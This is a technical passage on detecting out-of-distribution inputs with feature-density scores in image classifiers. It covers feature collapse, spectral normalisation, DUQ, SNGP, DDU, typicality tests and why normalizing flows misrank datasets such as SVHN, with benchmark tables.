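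A narrower Gaussian would have higher densities, so the encoder can compensate by shrinking its features. But the pseudo-counts are then very sensitive to the features' scale. With ten features, doubling the scale divides every density by $2^{10}=1024$. In the first row of the table, the pseudo-count would drop from 50 to about 0.05 and the class probability from 0.85 to 0.10, though the data are arranged the same way. Nearest-neighbour and flow scores don't have this problem, because doubling the scale of all the features doesn't change rankings by density. Posterior Networks can avoid it by keeping $z$ small, at the risk of discarding information that the classifier needs to tell many classes apart.

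## Whether the features keep the information that density needs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified about 95% of test images correctly. With dogs as the out-of-distribution data, the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'.

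*Feature collapse* occurs when a network gives different inputs, such as a dog and a cat, the same features. The two inputs then get the same density under any density model, so replacing the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, or fitting the Gaussians to more data, can't help.

### Why training discards information

The training loss depends on the features only through the softmax outputs. In the digit network, these come from ten weighted sums of 256 features, so the features can change in at least 247 independent directions without affecting the outputs. Keeping information in those directions doesn't lower the loss. Many training set-ups also penalise large weights, so computing anything the output layer ignores slightly increases the penalty.

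Discarding information can also improve accuracy. A classifier that ignores a digit's position needs fewer examples to learn what a 4 looks like. In the three-class network, fur alone would be enough to tell a cat from a truck or an aeroplane, but not from a dog.

Later layers can't recover what earlier ones have lost, because each layer receives only the output of the one before. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (2020), Postels, Blum and colleagues therefore compared densities at several depths. They reduced the number of dimensions in the activations, then fitted Gaussian mixtures to them. The table gives the OOD AUROC for the first layer and the deepest one they tested.

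| Known data | OOD data | First layer | Deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pictures of clothing | 0.975 | 0.811 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.907 |
| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90 degrees | 0.615 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.736 |

The first two rows fit the explanation, since the early layer detects more, but the third row doesn't. The first layers of an image network respond to small local patterns, which the researchers argue are unlikely to reflect a rotation of the whole image. In the last row, the house numbers nearly always had a higher density than the CIFAR-10 test images. The early layers had kept enough information to tell the two datasets apart, but the density ranked them in the wrong order. Keeping the information is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a density score to work.

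*Neural collapse*, the late-training tendency behind Kim and Yoon's MahaVar score, is an extreme case of a network discarding information. In the digit network, complete collapse would reduce each class's features to a single point, so the features would no longer distinguish one training image of a 4 from another. Only 9 of the 256 dimensions would remain in use.

Neural collapse, which concerns the training data, doesn't imply feature collapse, which concerns unfamiliar inputs. If the known classes shrink to ten points, an unfamiliar image that lands anywhere else is easy to detect. But an image that differs from a 4 only in ways the network ignores will land on the same point as the fours. Neural collapse can also distort the density estimate, because features of new images usually vary more than those of the training images. A covariance matrix fitted to nearly identical training features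 can therefore make ordinary test images look unfamiliar.

### Preserving distances

One remedy is to keep the distance between two inputs' features roughly in proportion to the distance between the inputs themselves:

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; K_U\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert,$$

where $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. This is a two-sided Lipschitz condition, also called *bi-Lipschitz*. If $K_L=0.5$ and $K_U=2$, two images at a distance of 10 have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because different inputs can't have the same features. The upper bound prevents a small change in the input from moving the features a long way, which would make ordinary new images look unfamiliar.

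The digit network can't satisfy the lower bound for all inputs. It maps 784 brightness values continuously to 256 features, and any such map gives some different inputs the same features. The bound could still hold among realistic images of digits, which vary in far fewer than 784 ways, but unfamiliar inputs needn't be realistic images of digits.

The condition also depends on how we measure distance between inputs, and the methods below in effect use the ordinary distance between pixel values. Suppose an image contains a white vertical stroke two pixels wide and 20 high, with white as 1 and black as 0. Moving the stroke one pixel sideways changes 40 pixels, a distance of about 6.3. Closing the top of a 4 with a bar of eight pixels might turn it into a 9, but the distance is only 2.8. With the same constants as before, the harmless shift must move the features by at least 3.2, while the meaningful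 change can move them by at most 5.7. Density is modelled on features because pixel distance is a poor measure of resemblance, but the condition partly ties distances between features back to distances between pixels.

A *gradient penalty* encourages distance preservation by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\bigl(\lVert J(x)\rVert_F-1\bigr)^2.$$

$J(x)$ contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every input value, and $\lVert J(x)\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The two-sided penalty grows when the network is too sensitive or not sensitive enough. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) tested the penalty on two interleaved crescents of points in a plane. Their uncertainty estimates were significantly worse without it, and a one-sided version that only limits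 sensitivity from above didn't improve them.

Still, the penalty controls total sensitivity, not sensitivity in each direction. If a network has two inputs and a single feature $z=x_1$, the derivatives of $z$ are 1 and 0, so the penalty is zero everywhere even though $z$ does not depend on $x_2$.

*Spectral normalisation* limits each layer separately. A weight matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. During training, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen coefficient $c$, scales the matrix down until its norm is $c$. This gives only an upper bound. The lower bound comes from *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ never multiplies a distance by more than $L$, then

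$$(1-L)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\;\le\;\lVert x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\rVert\;\le\;(1+L)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

For $L$ below 1, no two inputs to the block can have the same output, but this guarantee weakens with depth. After ten blocks with $L=0.5$, the distance between two inputs may shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow by a factor of 58.

In practice, the coefficients are too large for the guarantee to apply. Mukhoti and colleagues set $c$ to 3 for Dirty-MNIST, and in their 2021 comparison of such methods, Postels and colleagues used 6 for MNIST and 7 for CIFAR-10. $L$ can then exceed 1, in which case $1-L$ is negative and the lower bound is trivial. For most methods, the comparison also did not constrain the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations. *probly* describes the resulting feature map as only "approximately bi-Lipschitz". Whether the approximation is good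 enough therefore has to be tested experimentally.

Both techniques slow training. In the same comparison, an ordinary network took 1.14 milliseconds per image, a Deep Deterministic Uncertainty network with spectral normalisation took 2.26, and a network with a gradient penalty took 3.68.

### Output layers that use distance

Van Amersfoort and colleagues combined the gradient penalty with a new output layer in *Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification*, or DUQ. Each class $c$ has a centroid $m_c$. In simplified form, the output for that class is

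$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-m_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

DUQ predicts the class with the largest output and uses that output as its confidence. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) explains that the loss treats each output $K_c$ as the probability that the input belongs to class $c$, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. The centroids are running averages of each class's features. When an input's features are far from every centroid, all the outputs are close to zero, so confidence falls, whereas a softmax layer's confidence could rise.

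DUQ can't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and two centroids are 4 apart. An ambiguous input halfway between them has an output of 0.135 for each class. An unfamiliar input 2 away from one centroid, on the side opposite the other, has the same largest output.

DUQ is also hard to train with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, and neither could Postels and colleagues, who blame noisy centroids. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same difficulty on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but suggests the gradient penalty may be the cause. DUQ did train in that study after a switch to spectral normalisation and a careful choice of settings, but the results remained unstable. Its OOD AUROC against house numbers was 0.887 with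 a spread of 0.063, compared with 0.896 and 0.016 for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty.

SNGP, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output layer. A *Gaussian process* treats each logit as an unknown function of the features and gives a mean and a variance for its value at any point. The variance is small near the training features and larger far from them. An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with a row for every training example, so SNGP uses an approximation. It computes a fixed set of random cosine functions of the features and fits a linear layer to them. An approximate Gaussian distribution over that layer's weights gives the variance $v(z)$.

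A common version of SNGP divides the logits by $\sqrt{1+\lambda v(z)}$ before applying softmax. Postels and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 30, which divides the logits by about 5.6 where $v(z)=1$. For the digit with logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros, confidence in "4" then falls from 0.84 to 0.20. Distance from the training data directly affects the class probabilities, but low confidence may again mean either that the input is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar.

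### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether these special output layers were needed. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), keeps the ordinary softmax layer, applies spectral normalisation to a residual network, and fits its Gaussians after training, each with its own covariance matrix. It does not need OOD images for tuning, input perturbation or a combination of layers. They suggest that Lee and colleagues needed these additions because they had left the feature space unregularised.

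DDU also changes the network so that it loses less information. Where a residual network halves an image's resolution, the shortcut around the block usually keeps only the top-left position of each two-by-two patch. DDU averages the whole patch instead. It also uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of removing them.

Mukhoti and colleagues reported the following OOD AUROCs in 2021 for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble averages the softmax outputs of five networks and uses the entropy of the average as its uncertainty score.

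| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU outperformed the other single networks on every dataset and roughly matched the ensemble, using a fraction of the compute. The ablation shows how much of this performance came from spectral normalisation. The softmax column is for networks trained without it.

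| Known data | OOD data | Softmax entropy | Density, no spectral normalisation | Density, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.781 | 0.831 |

In three of the five rows, most or all of the gain over softmax came from using the density. Spectral normalisation was decisive only in the last row, where density without it did worse than softmax. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections may already keep much of the information. On a VGG-16, which normally has no residual connections, adding spectral normalisation raised the OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN only from 0.893 to 0.896.

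On ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD data, DDU had an OOD AUROC of 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.517 with a VGG-16. The difference is consistent with residual connections helping to preserve information, but the two networks differ in other ways too. Even the ResNet-50 result is weak. It was better than softmax entropy, which scored about 0.51 with both networks, but softmax was bound to do badly because the compilers of ImageNet-O had selected images that a ResNet-50 classified confidently.

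Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on *active learning*, in which a model chooses the examples that people label next. They started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five images with the lowest feature density from a pool of about 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. Choosing images by softmax entropy never got beyond 50%, because ambiguous images also have high entropy. Choosing by the feature density of a VGG-16 also did significantly worse than DDU. In a separate test, the VGG-16's feature density failed to separate pictures of clothing from Dirty-MNIST digits, which is direct evidence of feature collapse.

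The method extends to labelling each pixel of an image. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, found that a class's features had similar means wherever its pixels lay in the image, so they could fit one Gaussian per class instead of one for each class at each pixel position. Their network took 264 milliseconds per image, while an ensemble of three networks took 876.

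Postels and colleagues got much weaker results from their own implementation of DDU. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, its OOD AUROC against SVHN was 0.663, compared with 0.925 for SNGP and 0.937 for an ensemble. Their DDU network was only 88% accurate on CIFAR-10, while Mukhoti and colleagues' was 96% accurate, so the two groups were not testing equally good features. Still, the result was about 0.3 below the published figure, which therefore may not carry over to a new network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also warns that single-network methods of this kind depend on architecture and training choices.

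### Making the features carry more

Another remedy is to also train the network on a task that it can't do with class information alone. Winkens and colleagues (2020) used *contrastive learning*, which Postels and colleagues include in their comparison. They made two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trained the network to match the two versions among many other images. The traits that all cats share don't distinguish one cat image from another, so the features have to retain details of the individual image. They pre-trained the network on this task, then trained it on the task and classification together, and finally fitted one Gaussian to the features of each class.

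In Postels and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, contrastive learning had the highest OOD AUROC against both SVHN (0.992) and CIFAR-100 (0.921). The network was more accurate than the others, at 94.5%, so longer training and more varied images may account for part of the gain. Contrastive learning also requires large batches of images, and it can discard whatever information the alterations change. A network trained to match recoloured versions of an image is less likely to keep information about colour, which is a problem if an input is unfamiliar because of its colour.

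Postels, Blum and colleagues used reconstruction instead. A second network, the *decoder*, tries to rebuild the input from the features at a chosen layer, giving $\hat x$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,\text{MSE}(x,\hat x),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error over the pixels. If two inputs had identical features, the decoder would produce the same image for both, so discarding their differences raises the loss. This only applies to the training images, though. The loss doesn't directly require the features to keep what is distinctive about an image of a kind the network never saw. The error is also an average over pixels, so a small but important detail counts for little.

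They tried this with MNIST against pictures of clothing and with SVHN against STL-10. In both cases the OOD AUROC rose with $\lambda$, starting before classification accuracy noticeably fell. But choosing $\lambda$ was difficult because accuracy gave no indication of which density was right. When they gradually rotated the digits or added noise to the house numbers, networks with different values of $\lambda$ lost accuracy at the same rate, yet their densities flagged the altered images at very different rates.

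For a confidence score, we would also want stronger regularisation to produce better rankings of right and wrong predictions. Postels and colleagues measured this in 2021 on MNIST digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, using a score that is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. They reported its Pearson correlation with regularisation strength:

| Method | Type of regularisation | Correlation with error ranking |
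|---|---|---|
| DUQ | gradient penalty | −0.83 |
| DDU | spectral normalisation | −0.30 |
| SNGP | spectral normalisation | 0.58 |
| Reconstruction | decoder | 0.76 |

A smaller coefficient $c$ means stronger regularisation, so the signs of the correlations for DDU and SNGP depend on whether the calculation used $c$ or the regularisation strength. Either way, the correlation for DDU is weak. Postels and colleagues suspect this is because pixel distance is a poor measure of how much images differ.

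This isn't a very good test of spectral normalisation, however, because the network was a small multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers. Such networks usually have no residual connections, and spectral normalisation gives no lower bound without them. The result for DUQ also points to a practical problem with choosing the weight of its gradient penalty. Postels and colleagues chose it by the loss on held-out images, and the best value was zero on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Held-out images come from the known classes, so the loss on them reflects any harm the penalty does to classification but not its benefit for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

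### Large pre-trained networks

Pre-training on a large general dataset addresses the cause of feature collapse more directly, because the network has to distinguish far more than the known classes. In Ren and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score worked much better on a pre-trained and fine-tuned vision transformer than on a network trained from scratch, but worse on a pre-trained transformer without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had not yet narrowed that transformer's features to the known classes, so the low result again suggests that a density score needs more than features that retain a lot of information.

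Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information is missing from the features of ImageNet classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on those features to separate in-distribution images from OOD ones, then tested it on held-out images of both kinds. This classifier had a large advantage over a real detector, which has no access to the OOD features. It still could not clearly separate the two kinds on hard datasets such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes similar to those in ImageNet.

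Li and colleagues treat the difference between this classifier's AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based method can remove, but that claim is too strong because the classifier is linear. If familiar features formed a ring and unfamiliar ones lay at its centre, no straight line would separate them, but distance from the centre would do so perfectly. In Li and colleagues' comparison of existing methods, however, even the best one consistently did worse than the linear classifier.

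The error shrinks slowly as networks grow. The largest network tested was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pre-trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data, and its features still left an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. A softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images for this network, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50. Missing information explains only part of the difficulty, since much of the gap between existing scores and the linear classifier came from directions irrelevant to the OOD data.

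Results for networks pre-trained on internet-scale data also need careful interpretation, because a class that is absent from ImageNet may be common in the pre-training data. The network may separate that class well because it was trained on thousands of examples of it, and may do much worse on a class that is also missing from the pre-training data.

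## Whether low density means out-of-distribution

The third premise is that feature density is lower for inputs unlike the training data than for ordinary new inputs. This can be false even if the features keep all the relevant information and the density estimate is exact.

### High density where there are no data

Consider a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, meaning 1,000 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. At a distance $r$ from the centre, its log density is

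$$\log q(z)=-\tfrac12 r^2-500\log 2\pi,$$

which is highest at the centre. But the squared distance of a random sample is the sum of 1,000 squared features that average 1 each, so it is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples therefore lie about $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$ from the centre, nearly all of them between 29 and 34. The log density there is about 500 below its peak.

Samples almost never land near the centre because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{999}$, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by more than $10^{300}$. Up to a radius of 31.6, the volume grows faster than the density falls. The chance that a sample lands within half that radius is below $10^{-138}$. Statisticians call the shell that contains nearly all the samples the *Gaussian annulus*.

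A density score gives the centre the highest confidence, although no training example lies near it. The Mahalanobis score does the same with class means, because an input exactly at a mean has a distance of 0, far less than that of any ordinary member of the class. The plain Mahalanobis score accepted blank images because their features were short, which may be a real example of this.

The obvious remedy is to flag inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, base a test on the *typical set*, the points whose negative log density is close to its average $H$, the entropy:

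$$\bigl|-\log q(z)-H\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

For the standard Gaussian, this condition becomes $\tfrac12\lvert r^2-1000\rvert\le\varepsilon$, which describes a shell around a radius of 31.6. For a model of images, the test works on batches:

1. Estimate $H$ by averaging the negative log density over the training images.
2. Draw many batches of held-out images, and measure how far each batch's average lies from $H$.
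3. Set $\varepsilon$ so that 99% of these batches fall within it.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies farther from $H$ than $\varepsilon$.

The table shows what share of batches from new datasets the test flagged. Glow is a normalizing flow for images, and PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel at a time. In these cases, the test flagged at most 5% of in-distribution batches.

| Model and training data | New data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
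|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Averaging over 25 images removes most of the variation between individual images, but a confidence score has to judge one input at a time. In all four cases, most pairs of images passed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, add that batches in practice rarely contain only familiar or only unfamiliar inputs.

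In the last row, the printed letters had almost the same range of densities as the clothing, so no test based on density alone could separate them, even with larger batches. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with a Glow model trained on photographs of celebrities. On average, CIFAR-10 images were even closer to the entropy than new photographs of celebrities were.

Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property of the data one measures. The average of the 1,000 Gaussian features is close to 0 in nearly every sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The centre, where the average is 0, is therefore typical by that measure. A point with all 1,000 features equal to 1 has a squared distance of exactly 1,000, so it passes the density-based test, but its average is 32 standard deviations from the expected value.

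### Densities depend on the coordinates

Suppose a feature $z$ measures the diameter of a cell under a microscope, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and has density $q(z)=2z$, so large cells are more common than small ones. Another network might measure the cell's area, proportional to $z^2$, or its volume, proportional to $z^3$. We can compute any of the three from any other, so they carry the same information, but their densities differ. If $w=g(z)$ is an increasing function of $z$, the change-of-variables formula used in normalizing flows gives its density as $q(z)/g'(z)$, the old density divided by the slope of $g$. The table gives the densities for two cells.

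| Feature | Cell with diameter 0.2 | Cell with diameter 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter, $z$ | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Area, $z^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, $z^3$ | 3.33 | 0.74 |

Even with exact densities, the small cell would score as more unusual if the cells were measured by diameter, the large cell would score as more unusual if they were measured by volume, and the two would tie if they were measured by area.

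Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this problem is general. If a density is positive throughout a convex region, some invertible change of coordinates makes it uniform, as area did here. Every point then has the same log density, so a typicality test can't tell them apart. They also show how to produce any ranking we like. Given a continuous score $s(z)$ that stays above some positive minimum, we stretch one coordinate so that its slope is $q(z)/s(z)$ at every point. Dividing the old density $q(z)$ by this slope gives $s(z)$ as the new density.

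Requiring the features to follow a fixed overall distribution doesn't determine which inputs have low density. A normalizing flow, for example, maps the training data to a standard Gaussian, but with two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is another map to the same Gaussian that swaps their densities. Le Lan and Dinh construct this map by first making the distribution uniform. They then rotate a region around the two points so that the points trade places, with the rotation angle shrinking to zero at the region's edge. This rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first step restores the Gaussian.

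Class probabilities don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides every class's density at a point by the same number, which cancels in Bayes' rule. Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an outlier shouldn't depend on how we describe it either.

An example with coloured pixels shows how rarity differs from density. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, and nearly all the others are black or almost black. The white pixels stand out, but their range of colour values has only a thousandth of the volume of the black pixels' range, so both have the same density. The only low-density pixels are a few in a particular dark grey, which people would hardly notice.

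One reply is that a network's features are not arbitrary coordinates, because training arranges them so that the output layer can separate the classes with weighted sums. An invertible linear change of the features preserves this separation and divides all densities by the same constant, so inputs keep the same ranking by density. A nonlinear change usually doesn't preserve the separation. But this argument only covers the directions that the output layer uses, and a density score uses every direction in feature space.

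Le Lan and Dinh also answer that the problem remains even if every feature is relevant and meaningful, because we can still stretch each axis separately. For example, we could describe a cell's size by its diameter or its volume. Their theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that trained networks have bad coordinates, and they acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to mislead density methods. The choice of coordinates still matters in practice. Mahalanobis++ divides features by their length, a nonlinear change that improved detection on most networks.

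The proofs also require the density to be positive everywhere. If images of house numbers have zero density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, they have zero density in any coordinates, and an exact density would detect them all. Concurrent work made this assumption and concluded that any failure to detect them is an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes the density positive for every image. The common density models also give every input positive density, so their rankings depend on the coordinates whichever side is right.

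A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the slope cancels. Suppose the diameters of unfamiliar cells are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ratio of familiar to unfamiliar density is then 0.4 for the small cell and 1.8 for the large one, whether we measure cells by diameter, area or volume. If unfamiliar cells are instead spread evenly by volume, the ratios are 3.33 and 0.74, which reverses the ranking. The ranking still depends on how we assume unfamiliar cells are distributed, but the ratio makes that assumption explicit. Thresholding a plain density is equivalent to assuming an even spread in whatever coordinates the network uses, while Relative Mahalanobis assumes a broad Gaussian.

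Li and colleagues use a one-feature example to show that the exact density of the familiar data may not be the best density for detection. Familiar and unfamiliar values are both Gaussian with variance 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. The exact density of the familiar data ranks values by their closeness to 0 and has an OOD AUROC of 0.855. It assigns low confidence to a value of −2, although unfamiliar values almost never fall there. A Gaussian with its mean far to the left fits the familiar data poorly, but it assigns higher confidence to smaller values and so reaches 0.921, the highest AUROC possible in this example.

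### Image models that gave new data a higher density

Density models of whole images had already failed. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on one dataset and measured the density it assigned to images from another. They reported density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

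| Training data | Test images of the same kind | New images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value makes the natural log density of the house numbers about 2,300 higher on average. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses and reconstructs images, also gave the house numbers a higher density. Averaging the densities of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. In the reverse test, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers.

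Nalisnick and colleagues trace the asymmetry to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Similarly, for the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, new data with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 instead of 1 lie about 28 from the centre, and their log density is about 100 higher than that of ordinary samples. Their derivation is an approximation for a restricted version of Glow, but it correctly predicts that making images greyer raises their density. Images of a single colour had the highest density under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

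Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the flow's coupling steps, each of which predicts some of the pixels from the rest, subtracts the prediction and magnifies what remains. If the prediction is accurate to within 0.1, the step can multiply the error by 10 and still keep it within 1 of the Gaussian's centre. Multiplying by 10 adds $\log 10\approx2.3$ to the log density. With a prediction accurate to within 0.01, the step can multiply by 100, which adds 4.6. Images with predictable pixels therefore get a high density.

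Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whatever the picture shows, so a flow trained only on clothing accurately predicted the hidden pixels of digits from their neighbours. When the researchers hid half the image at a time, neighbours were of little use. The flow's first step instead stored information about one half in the other, and later steps used it to make the prediction, which also worked on digits.

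The flows were flexible enough to give one dataset a high density and another a low one when Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to. But ordinary training only rewards a high density at the training images, and many density functions that do equally well on those images differ on others. The architecture determines which of these functions training finds. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling steps made copying pixel values harder and improved out-of-distribution detection.

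Kirichenko and colleagues also report that flows detected out-of-distribution inputs better when trained on high-level features instead of pixels. This is probably because such features contain much less of the local detail that makes pixels easy to predict, so the flow has to model differences in what the images show. The features have to come from deep enough in the network. When Postels, Blum and colleagues tested first-layer activations, house numbers still had a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

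More recent image generators can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, which learns to remove noise from images, using its training loss as the score. The model was trained on ImageNet, but it often reconstructed noisy photographs of textures accurately too. It failed badly at detecting those textures as out-of-distribution but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

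A density that fits a network's features better isn't necessarily better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Li and colleagues fitted the usual Gaussians with a shared covariance to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually mixed the covariance with the identity matrix. The density fitted new ImageNet images less and less well, but its OOD AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. This mixing is the same calculation as shrinkage, which is normally used when there is too little data to estimate the covariance well. ImageNet has enough data, so the improvement more plausibly comes from giving less weight to low-variance directions.

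A density can also describe the known data in too much detail. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that captures these frequencies would rate every dog as more likely to be out-of-distribution than any cat, which doesn't help detect other animals.

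### Directions that matter for one kind of new data

Ren and colleagues found that uninformative directions can hide the few in which new images differ from familiar ones. Li and colleagues measured how much this worsens OOD detection on ImageNet, using two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each OOD dataset, they pooled its features with ImageNet's and found the directions in which the combined features varied most. They then computed the Mahalanobis score using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, and kept whichever number gave the highest OOD AUROC.

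This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear classifier trained on OOD features. Most of the Mahalanobis score's avoidable error on those networks therefore came from directions irrelevant to the dataset. A real detector couldn't use this procedure, because the procedure uses the OOD images both to find the directions and to decide how many to keep.

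On one vision transformer, the 32 directions selected as best for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse. Tuning a detector to one kind of unfamiliar image can therefore make it worse at detecting others.

Methods that use only familiar data recovered little of the gain. On the vision transformers, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM (which combines features with logits) did only slightly better than the plain score on ImageNet-OOD, or did worse. A Gaussian density weights each direction according to how much the training features vary along it, but the training data don't show which directions will distinguish an unfamiliar input.

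### Results on current benchmarks

These objections rule out a guarantee, but density scores still do well in recent comparisons. Janiak and colleagues followed the procedure of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, with ImageNet as the known data and five OOD datasets. They tested 12 image transformers with thresholds set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. The average false-positive rates were:

| Score | Average false-positive rate |
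|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% |
| ViM | 38.2% |
| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | 40.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Largest logit | 53.0% |

The plain Mahalanobis score beat softmax confidence on all 12 networks, by 10.8 to 21.5 points. On average, the normalised and relative versions matched the plain score or slightly improved on it. Low feature density is therefore a better sign of unfamiliar images than low softmax confidence on these networks, but even the best score accepted about a third of the OOD images as in-distribution.

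The ranking depends on the architecture. The Mahalanobis score beat the neighbour distance on nine of the 12 transformers. But it did far worse than both the neighbour distance and ODIN in the 2022 tests by Sun and colleagues on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The two studies used different OOD datasets, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

Training data also matter. The next table covers four families of transformer. Some of the networks trained on a larger labelled set, usually ImageNet-21k, before training on ImageNet. ImageNet-21k has many thousands more categories. The CLIP networks had also trained on captioned images.

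| Network | Larger labelled set first | Softmax | $k$-th neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | no | 56.5% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| ViT | yes | 53.7% | 47.7% | 35.7% |
| ViT, large | yes | 44.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% |
| DeiT3 | no | 55.0% | 47.5% | 43.3% |
| DeiT3 | yes | 56.7% | 37.0% | 37.6% |
| DeiT3, large | yes | 58.1% | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| CLIP | no | 55.2% | 41.1% | 40.2% |
| CLIP | yes | 49.0% | 32.5% | 33.5% |
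| CLIP, large | yes | 45.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| EVA02 | no | 53.2% | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| EVA02 | yes | 53.0% | 42.3% | 40.8% |

In three of the four families, all except EVA02, the extra training data improved the density scores, and it helped the Mahalanobis score more than softmax. For DeiT3, softmax confidence got slightly worse as the density scores improved.

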